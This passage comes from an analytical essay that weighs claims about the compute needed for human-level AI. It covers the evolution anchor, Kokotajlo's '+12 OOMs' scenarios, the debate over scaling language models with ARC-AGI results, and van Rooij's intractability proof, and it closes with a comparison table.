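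Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI with effects as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. Sempere (2022) quotes her calculation in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. Nervous systems have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at a time and that their brains averaged 10⁴ operations a second, her figure for a nematode, a tiny worm. Multiplying these three numbers gives 10⁴¹ operations. She gave this estimate a weight of only 10% in her forecast, but Sempere found it especially persuasive as an upper limit, because he thought that using as much computation as evolution did would probably produce human-level intelligence.

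Sempere objects that the estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate an environment. A program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its network, and a simulated worm needs something to eat and something to flee from. He doesn't know how detailed the environment would have to be. He considers possibilities ranging from the video game Minecraft, which runs on about 5 × 10¹¹ operations a second, to a planet with a realistic atmosphere.

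Running one copy of Minecraft for 10¹⁶ seconds takes 5 × 10²⁷ operations, which is negligible beside the 10⁴¹ needed for the brains. But one copy can't hold 10²¹ creatures. If each creature needed its own copy, the total would be about 5 × 10⁴⁸ operations, tens of millions of times more than for the brains. So simulating the world could add almost nothing to the total computation or make up nearly all of it, depending on how much of the world the creatures can share.

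Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected the published criticisms and what each would do to the estimate:

| What the estimate covers | Operations |
|---|---|
| Energy reaching Earth, used as efficiently as a human body computes | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Brains only (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| Energy reaching Earth, used as efficiently as physics allows | 10⁴⁵ |
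| Brains only, with an allowance for luck | up to 10⁴⁷ |
| Every molecule on Earth | 10⁶⁰ |

They tried to improve on Sempere's figures for the environment but gave up after about twenty hours. One of their reasons matters for the whole argument. Designing a small, simple world would save computation, but the estimate would then be a guess about what might be enough rather than a description of what evolution took.

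Shulman and Bostrom are more hopeful about artificial worlds. Evolution wasn't directed at intelligence, and much of it consisted of things like the contest between parasites and immune systems. An engineer could reward reasoning directly and keep big brains from using so much of the creature's energy. They say this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude "for aught we know", and a reply to the forum version of Sempere's post suggests six. These hopes are reasonable, but each shortcut makes the simulation less like the one process known to have produced intelligence, and so weakens the historical evidence that the simulation would work.

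The fact that evolution produced us may not show that evolution produces intelligence easily. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets that have life. The intelligent inhabitants of such a planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved almost everywhere. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, and they disagree about how to reason in such cases.

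According to the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random member of the class of all observers. If that class is everyone who evolved to human-level intelligence, all of them live on planets where evolution succeeded, so we can't infer from our existence how rare success is. According to the self-indication assumption, we should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. This raises the odds of easy evolution over hard evolution by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would outweigh practically any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from so little evidence.

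Without the self-indication assumption, we have to rely on evidence that the selection effect doesn't distort. Octopuses, crows and elephants all use tools and have good memories. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system, so evolution produced complex learning more than once from that starting point. This rules out many ways in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve. Others remain possible because the shared ancestor already had neurons and no other living species has reached human-level intelligence.

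With unlimited computing power, luck matters much less. If one planet in a million produces intelligence, we should expect to simulate about a million planets, which raises the total from 10⁴¹ operations to 10⁴⁷. If one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does, the total is far beyond Lloyd's limit for the universe but still finite. So an exact simulation of physics, repeated for many planets, comes close to being a conceptual solution, although nobody could ever run it. It would need physics that a computer can simulate, suitable starting conditions, and a test for intelligence.

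The version with 10⁴¹ operations is much less complete. Lin's *Biological Anchors external review* points out that we don't know how to specify a set of possible brain designs that contains one capable of general intelligence and that a computer could search efficiently. The world and the rewards would also have to be specified, and no proof covers any of this. The estimate also doesn't predict what a smaller run should produce, for example that creatures should navigate as well as bees after 10³⁰ operations. If a full run failed, its designers could blame the world, the range of designs or bad luck, and as things stand nobody could show that they were wrong.

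### A trillion times more computing power

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo imagines that a fairy made all computers a trillion times faster (12 orders of magnitude, or "OOMs") in 2016. The largest AI projects of 2020 would then have used 10³⁵ operations instead of 10²³. He asks what people could have built by the end of 2020 with the ideas they had, and how likely it is that any of it would have been transformative.

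Kokotajlo says that more computing power could obviously produce transformative AI eventually. He mentions the universal approximation theorem, which as we saw shows less than that, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He thinks the real dispute is about whether a "large but not too large" amount would be enough, and he proposes 10³⁵ operations as that amount. Ashley's researcher never proposes a specific amount. Kokotajlo puts the probability that 10³⁵ operations would be enough at 90%, and says it would be 99% if he ignored other people's opinions. Cotra's report implies about 50%.

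The post describes five projects, each of which could use up much of the budget:

| Project | What it would do | What the description leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | Train a game-playing network the size of a human brain on 30,000 video games, then on text and video | Whether skill at games would carry over to other work |
| Amp(GPT-7) | Train a vast language model, build organisations out of many calls to it, and breed the best ones | What the organisations have to do well to survive |
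| Crystal Nights | Evolve creatures in a virtual world | How to be a million times more efficient than evolution, since Cotra's estimate is 10⁴¹ |
| Skunkworks | Design machines by testing millions of variations in detailed simulations | Which inventions would follow |
| Neuromorph | Simulate a roughly scanned brain, then adjust it over 100,000 generations | How to connect the neurons, and how to score the results |

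These are only sketches, and Kokotajlo, a philosopher, asks readers to imagine the version that experts would build. The descriptions are also much clearer about what goes into each project than about what comes out. For Amp(GPT-7), he multiplies 50,000 organisations by 50,000 generations, 100 million calls each, 10¹⁷ parameters and six operations per parameter, which gives 1.5 × 10³⁵ operations. A reader noted that running a network takes only two operations per parameter, but that the calculation allows each call to produce just one token (a word or part of a word). With two operations per parameter and 1,000 tokens per call, the project would need 5 × 10³⁷ operations, 500 times the budget.

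The fairy supplies speed, memory and bandwidth, but not measurements. An aerospace engineer replied that the limiting factor in many of their problems is good experimental data, for example on how fuel sloshes in zero gravity. A more detailed simulation of the wrong physics wouldn't help. Kokotajlo largely agreed, but thought that simulations that are already useful would become more useful.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the most useful objection, because it applies the claim to a simulation small enough to run. The nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Using Kokotajlo's own figure of 1.2 million operations a second per neuron, Shah calculated that simulating 100 worms for a day each over 100 generations would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would have cost roughly $3 at the time. He asked why nobody had done this for a worm if Neuromorph has a good chance of producing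 a mind from a human brain scan.

Kokotajlo answered that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, since a worm's genes can specify each neuron individually, while human genes can't, so humans have to rely on learning. He also said he wasn't trying to copy any particular creature. Shah replied that even if worms were a hundred times harder, the experiment would cost only $300. Shah expected the human version to fail because so many details were unspecified, such as how the neurons connect and how signals reach them, and trying all the possibilities would use up the budget. Neither of them knew the research on worms well enough to resolve the disagreement. Kokotajlo still put Neuromorph's chances above 50%, though he thought it the weakest of the five.

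A small version of Amp(GPT-7) was also feasible. The computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would have been enough to breed 1,600 organisations for 1,600 generations, giving each organisation 10,000 calls of ten tokens. The post doesn't predict the result of such an experiment, so a failure wouldn't have counted against the larger version.

Kokotajlo later listed ways he could be wrong. One was that the scaling laws might break, and he put the chance of this happening within the next six orders of magnitude at about 20%. People can check this prediction on the way to 10³⁵.

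Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's report, says that the scaling laws have mostly held. It also says that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, grew 10.7 times a year, while Cotra had expected 3.6. Raw computing power alone grew as fast as she had expected effective compute to grow. Most of her error was in algorithms, which became three times as efficient every year when she had expected a gain of about 30%. Over six years, her expected rate multiplies effective compute by about 2,200, and the measured rate multiplies it by 1.5 million.

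By this measure, AI developers have covered about half of Kokotajlo's twelve orders of magnitude. That makes an early arrival of transformative AI more likely, but it is little evidence about whether 10³⁵ operations would be enough. In *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, a reader took the post to assume that the extra computing power could arrive soon, and Kokotajlo denied it. His claim was about how much computing power is needed, not how fast it grows. By his calculation, raising the probability that 10³⁵ operations would be enough from Cotra's 50% to 80% would move her forecast from about 2050 to about 2040 without changing any assumption about growth.

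Language models now routinely call search engines, write code and pass work to copies of themselves, much as Kokotajlo described for Amp(GPT-7). Genewein and colleagues cite programs that use evolutionary search to find faster ways of multiplying matrices and to improve the design of computer chips. These systems used a tiny fraction of 10³⁵ operations, which supports his claim. But they also rely on training methods invented after 2020, so they don't show what the ideas of 2020 would have achieved.

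For the same reason, nobody will ever test the claim exactly as he stated it. A company that could afford 10³⁵ operations wouldn't spend them on algorithms from 2020. Supplying the energy could also be difficult. Vasco Grilo, a reader of the post, calculated that if each operation erases a million bits, even a computer at the theoretical limit of efficiency would need nearly three times the electricity the world generated in 2022. A design that erased fewer bits would need proportionally less.

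### Larger language models

The claim that larger language models will suffice is harder to examine, because people mean different things by it. "Suffice" could mean passing professional exams, replacing most office workers or doing original science without help. Few people who make the claim say how much computing power it would take. "Language model" now covers systems that learn from images as well as text, practise on problems with checkable answers, and use other software for hours at a time. If the next model is larger and also trained in a new way, the algorithm has changed as well as the computing power.

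Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known opponent of the claim. In an interview with the French magazine Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), he calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. One of his long-standing arguments compares their training data with what a child sees. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. A large language model of a few years ago trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, a fiftieth as much, and text leaves out much of what the child learns about how objects move.

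If LeCun is right, the models lack something that computing power can't supply. But people who are blind from birth receive none of those visual bytes and are just as intelligent as everyone else, so the number of bytes can't be what matters most. Developers can also train models on video. If that worked, he could fairly say that the new data had made the difference.

His other well-known argument is that errors accumulate because a language model writes one word at a time. If each word has a 1% chance of taking the answer off course, and no later word can repair the damage, a 100-word answer has a 37% chance of being right and a 1,000-word answer has about one chance in 23,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions are doubtful, because models now often correct their earlier mistakes, and many mistakes don't affect the conclusion. The argument therefore doesn't prove that larger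 models will fail, although the proponents haven't proved their claim either.

The ARC-AGI tests provide some of the most striking experimental evidence. Chollet designed the first in 2019 to measure how efficiently a solver learns. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A harder version followed in 2025. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, puts the solver into small interactive games without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, humans can solve all of the games.

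The table shows five comparisons from the Foundation's published results. None of them isolates the effect of a larger model.

| Test | Comparison | Scores | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4o (2024) | 0% and 5% | Size, data and training methods |
| ARC-AGI-1 | An early version of OpenAI's o3 with 172 times more computing power per puzzle (2024) | 76% and 88% | Number of attempts |
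| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro alone and inside another company's software (2025) | 31% and 54% | Software around the model, at nearly 40 times the cost |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 0.5% and 30% | The model, in ways its developer hasn't fully published |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra in two different harnesses (2026) | 63% and 99.9% | Harness |

A harness is the software that shows a model the task, stores its notes and carries out its moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the Foundation published in September 2026, reports two scores for Astra. The lower score comes from the standard harness that the Foundation uses to compare companies, and the higher one from a harness with features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's memory. The model was the same, so the harness alone accounts for the difference of 37 percentage points, which is larger than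 the gap between the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5.

Training methods made a similar difference earlier. Four years of larger models and more data raised scores on the first test from 0% to 5%. OpenAI then trained o3 by rewarding it for reaching correct answers through long reasoning, and included puzzles from the test's public training set. It scored 76%. Once that training was in place, using 172 times as much computing power for extra attempts added another 12 points, or about 5 for each tenfold increase. This is the cleanest comparison in the table, but the extra computing power was used to run the model, not to make it larger.

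To isolate the effect of size, a company would have to train one design at several sizes with the same methods and the same kind of data, then test all of them in the same harness. Gundlach and colleagues did this for small models and measured loss. Only a few companies could afford to do it for the largest models, and they have little reason to build a model without their latest improvements.

The results count against some of the sceptics' predictions. In March 2026, a score below 1% on games that any person can learn could be used to argue that language models can't handle new situations, but that argument was out of date within six months. LeCun can still reply that he wasn't talking about a model with a new kind of training and an elaborate harness. A success can refute his claim only if he has said beforehand what would count as a language model and as success.

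Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which would multiply it ten billion times in a decade if the trend continues. They say nobody can give a definitive answer about how capabilities will respond. If each equal improvement needs ten times more effective compute, progress will be steady and fairly slow. If capabilities grow in proportion to effective compute, progress will be explosive. A proponent could turn the claim into an engineering claim by picking one task, one training recipe and one curve relating performance to compute. People have already done this for the loss on a given kind of text, but nobody has done it for "human-level intelligence".

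### A proof that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues say they have proved mathematically that nobody can create human-like intelligence by machine learning in practice. They allow that thinking may be a kind of computation, but argue that finding the right program from examples takes an astronomical amount of work, so any systems that appear soon will be "at best decoys".

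In the thought experiment, an engineer can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented, and can draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she has time to use. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves appropriately more often than chance by a non-negligible margin. This is a low standard, since a machine that met it could still behave very unlike a person.

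The theorem is that this problem is intractable, in the sense that a fast method for solving every case of it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, a large class that includes the satisfiability problem. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. If they are right, the work needed in the hardest cases grows faster than any fixed power of the length of the situations. A million-fold increase in computing power would then help about as little as it helps the program that tries every setting of *n* switches.

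The theorem is compatible with claims about unlimited computing power. With enough computing power, the engineer could run every program up to the permitted length, each for a limited time, and keep one that fits her examples. Van Rooij and colleagues claim that the task needs more computing power than is attainable.

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied the same year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. The theorem covers a method that would have to work for every possible source of examples within very broad limits, whereas the engineer only needs one that works for human behaviour.

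Suppose the situations are long strings of digits and the behaviour is to say yes or no. One possible source of examples says yes exactly when a string contains a hidden message in an unbreakable code. No method could learn that rule from examples in a reasonable time, so no method can learn quickly from every possible source. But people don't behave like that source, so a proof that no method can learn every rule quickly leaves open whether one could learn human behaviour.

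The proof uses no fact about people, so replacing the human in it with a thermostat would show equally well that nobody can learn to imitate a thermostat, which anyone can do after watching one for a few minutes. Human behaviour may be one of the hard cases, since it is vastly richer than a thermostat's, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. A repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely enough to determine which sources of examples count. It would also have to account for every learning method's built-in preferences for some patterns over others, which can make a method fast on data that suits it but ineffective on other data. Minsky and Papert's proof about exclusive-or worked because they specified both the target and the machine exactly.

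The theorem also describes only how the worst-case learning time grows with size, so it can't be used to predict the time for any particular size, such as a conversation of a thousand words. The satisfiability problem is just as intractable in the worst case, yet the newer solvers in Fichte and colleagues' experiment solved about 95% of the test problems.

It is hard to say what would make van Rooij and colleagues give up their conclusion. A fast general method for problems in NP would make the theorem useless, but hardly anyone expects one. A machine that talked and worked like a person ought to refute their practical claim, but they already call such machines decoys, so they would need to say how to tell a decoy from the real thing.

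### The cases side by side

The verdicts below apply to each claim as its proponents stated it. An engineering claim, unlike a conceptual solution, has to specify an attainable amount of resources.

| Claim | Computing power | Main gap | What could count against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A semantic network would be intelligent | Unstated | The rules for using the links, and the facts | Nothing, as stated | Neither yet |
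| Exhaustive search would play perfect chess | Finite but impractical | None, apart from cost | An error in the proof | Conceptual solution |
| AIXI would be intelligent | A hypercomputer | The choice of universal machine, and the agent's place in its world | A proof that it does badly, which exists for some machines | Conceptual solution for maximising reward by its own weights, but not yet for intelligence |
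| Simulated evolution would produce human-level intelligence | 10⁴¹ operations, or far more | The world, the range of designs and the role of luck | Failed runs in a world specified beforehand | Neither yet, though exact physics on enough planets comes close to a conceptual solution |
| The ideas of 2020 would produce transformative AI | 10³⁵ operations | Detailed designs, and predictions for small versions | Scaling laws that break early, or cheap experiments that fail | Neither yet, but the stated amount brings it closer to an engineering claim |
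| Larger language models will suffice | Usually unstated | What "suffice" means, and which changes besides size are allowed | A missed prediction for a named task and training recipe | Neither yet, although predictions of loss are engineering claims |
| Learning human-like intelligence is intractable | More than anyone could attain | A link between the theorem and actual human behaviour | A machine that meets an agreed standard of human-likeness | Neither yet, because the theorem is about a much broader problem |
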